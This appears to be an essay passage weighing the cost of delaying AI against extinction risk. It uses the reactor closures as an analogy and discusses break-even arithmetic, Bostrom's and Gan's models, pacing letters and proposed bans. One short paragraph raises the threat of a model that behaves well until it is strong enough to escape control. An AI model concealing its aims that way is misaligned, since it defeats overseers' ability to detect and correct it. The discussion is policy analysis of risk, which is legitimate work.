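When a reactor closes, grid records show which coal and gas plants run harder. The harm from delaying AI is harder to trace because people carry on as before, and doctors miss tumours or tired drivers crash when AI might have helped. The lesson from reactors, that forgoing a technology can do more harm than using it, fits well for an AI system that can do only limited harm. Suppose a diagnostic system would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and cause 200 through its mistakes. Waiting a year for tests that halve the mistakes would lead to 4,800 more deaths during that year and 100 fewer in each year afterwards, so it would take 48 years for the lives saved to equal the lives lost.

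The harm from delaying more powerful AI systems is much harder to estimate. Existing models could keep running during a pause, so people would lose only the benefits the next ones would have added, and researchers have no measure like deaths per terawatt-hour for estimating that loss.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests that superintelligence could lead to cures for all diseases and to therapies that reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence prevented every death, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, far more than fossil-fuel pollution causes each year. That figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be a small fraction of it.

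### A worst case without a known limit

Physics limits how bad a reactor accident can be, and Germany's closures failed the break-even test even with the highest estimate of Chernobyl's toll. Regulators could also learn from accidents. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates its rules after incidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas people who fear an AI takeover expect no chance to correct mistakes afterwards.

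Most AI failures so far have been small enough to learn from. That is reassuring only if a large failure would resemble the small ones. If a model behaved well until it was strong enough to escape control, there would be little warning.

Arguments for caution also run into a problem if they treat the possible loss as unlimited. If the loss is large enough, even an invented probability can justify any delay, and the same reasoning could justify rushing, since AI might prevent some other catastrophe. Advocates of delay need evidence that the danger is real and that waiting would reduce it.

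### A break-even test for delay

The break-even rule for Germany's closures needs one change for AI, because a delay may reduce the danger without removing it. Delay pays when

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the delay reduces the chance of catastrophe, $L$ is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and $C$ is the cost of the delay. As a rough illustration, let the catastrophe be human extinction and count only the 8.2 billion people alive now. If AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, a year's delay pays only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.076 points is enough.

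The table assumes that a year of extra safety work removes a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk was to begin with.

| Chance of extinction without delay | Expected lives saved by a year's delay | If the delay costs 6.2 million lives | If it costs 62 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 820,000 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 1% | 8.2 million | Wait | Go ahead |
| 10% | 82 million | Wait | Wait |

Serious researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction span a wider range than this table covers. The assumption that a year's work removes a tenth of the risk is also a guess. If the extra year produced no useful safety research, or let a more careless rival take the lead, waiting would cause deaths without preventing any.

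Gan, an economist, modelled this second uncertainty, starting from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% risk at full speed. In Gan's main schedule, a company first puts all its compute into safety research, then does the development it would have done anyway. Because compute quadruples every year in the model, a company that starts development a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In one version, the risk falls to 8%.

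The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is less than 57% as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply, no schedule can keep the monthly risk under Gan's limit without delaying development by more than a year. Slowing down without extra safety work could raise the total risk, because a powerful model carries some risk every month it is in use.

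### The arguments for speed and for caution

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

where $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

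Bostrom favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, rather than launching immediately at such odds. When he assumes that the risk falls over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the danger is very high and safety research is slow. He also thinks superintelligence could reduce other threats, such as new biological weapons, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The deaths in cold homes after Japan's reactor shutdown support that last point.

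The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people, whereas a heart patient can choose surgery for himself. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future generations, and anyone who counts them might accept a very long delay for a small reduction in risk, as Bostrom showed in 2003.

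The 1,400-year figure is at least as speculative as the fear of extinction, because nobody has shown that superintelligence could stop people ageing. Extinction would also be irreversible, whereas governments could end an unnecessary delay, although people would have died in the meantime. Fukushima supports the case for caution, since TEPCO's managers had put off acting on their own staff's tsunami warning.

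### Would rules on AI be hard to reverse?

*The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* draws a warning from American environmental law. A 1970 act requiring environmental reviews delayed many energy projects, and half a century later politicians were still making only minor changes to it.

The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, sees the opposite problem. Its *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that the US government is fast-tracking reactors to supply AI data centres. Its *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that officials are using the AI race with China to discard safety thresholds that survived the Cold War. Old rules can evidently change quickly when a rich industry and a government both want them to.

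The nuclear industry found it harder to recover lost skills than to regain permission to build. The builders of Vogtle lacked experienced workers, and Germany's power companies began dismantling their reactors. A short pause in AI would do much less damage, because the chips and published research would still exist and compute would keep growing. A long ban, however, might scatter research teams and drive away investors.

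Some critics fear that enforcing a permanent ban would require a worldwide police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes some of them and replies that regulation could stifle one field while the rest of society carried on. Several countries did give up nuclear power without becoming police states. But reactors are easy to find and don't get smaller every year, while the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling.

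### Pacing, bans and agreements in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that slowing down could give safety work an extra year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project's options include a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and a rule that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old.

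The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds the term "pacing" vague and says no one should slow AI lightly. But it supports some preparation, partly because a political backlash could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, followed with specific proposals. Germany's hurried decision after Fukushima is a good argument for preparing early.

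A pause that lets companies keep serving customers resembles running existing reactors while building no new ones, so it avoids Germany's most expensive mistake, which was shutting down working reactors. Gan's 8% schedule is more like shutting them down, because customers would get nothing for the first two years and would lose 13% of the service's value over five years.

Rivals limit how long one country can pause alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that a leader could pause for about 12 months before its follower overtook it, but this only weakly confirms the estimate because the paper's model assumes a 12-month catch-up time. A longer pause would need an agreement and an inspection system that nobody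 has yet built.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want an indefinite global ban on developing more advanced AI, including research into better algorithms. Like the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would need the consent of every great power. If AI would have prevented every death, a 50-year delay would lead to 3.1 billion deaths at today's death rate. To save as many lives as it lost, the ban would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 38 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain without a ban, so by their estimate it would save many more lives than it lost. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, it would lose more than it saved, unless AI would have prevented only a small share of deaths or future generations are counted as well.

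Perry World House considers smaller agreements on AI and nuclear weapons more promising than new Cold War-style treaties, because concern about AI has already led to modest cooperation outside formal arms control.

AI companies could also police each other, as American nuclear utilities began to do after Three Mile Island through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) credits this system, which has close links to the industry's mutual insurer, with substantially raising safety standards, though federal regulators provided an important check. Each utility had reason to care about the others' reactors because one accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. AI companies share that risk, and an article in Just Security warns that a single large disaster could become "AI's Chernobyl moment" and stall the technology.

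Safety rules might therefore prevent the kind of backlash Andreessen fears. Ferguson, in his Hoover Institution paper, also looks to self-regulation backed by government power. But most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, so they have much more to lose by showing each other their mistakes.
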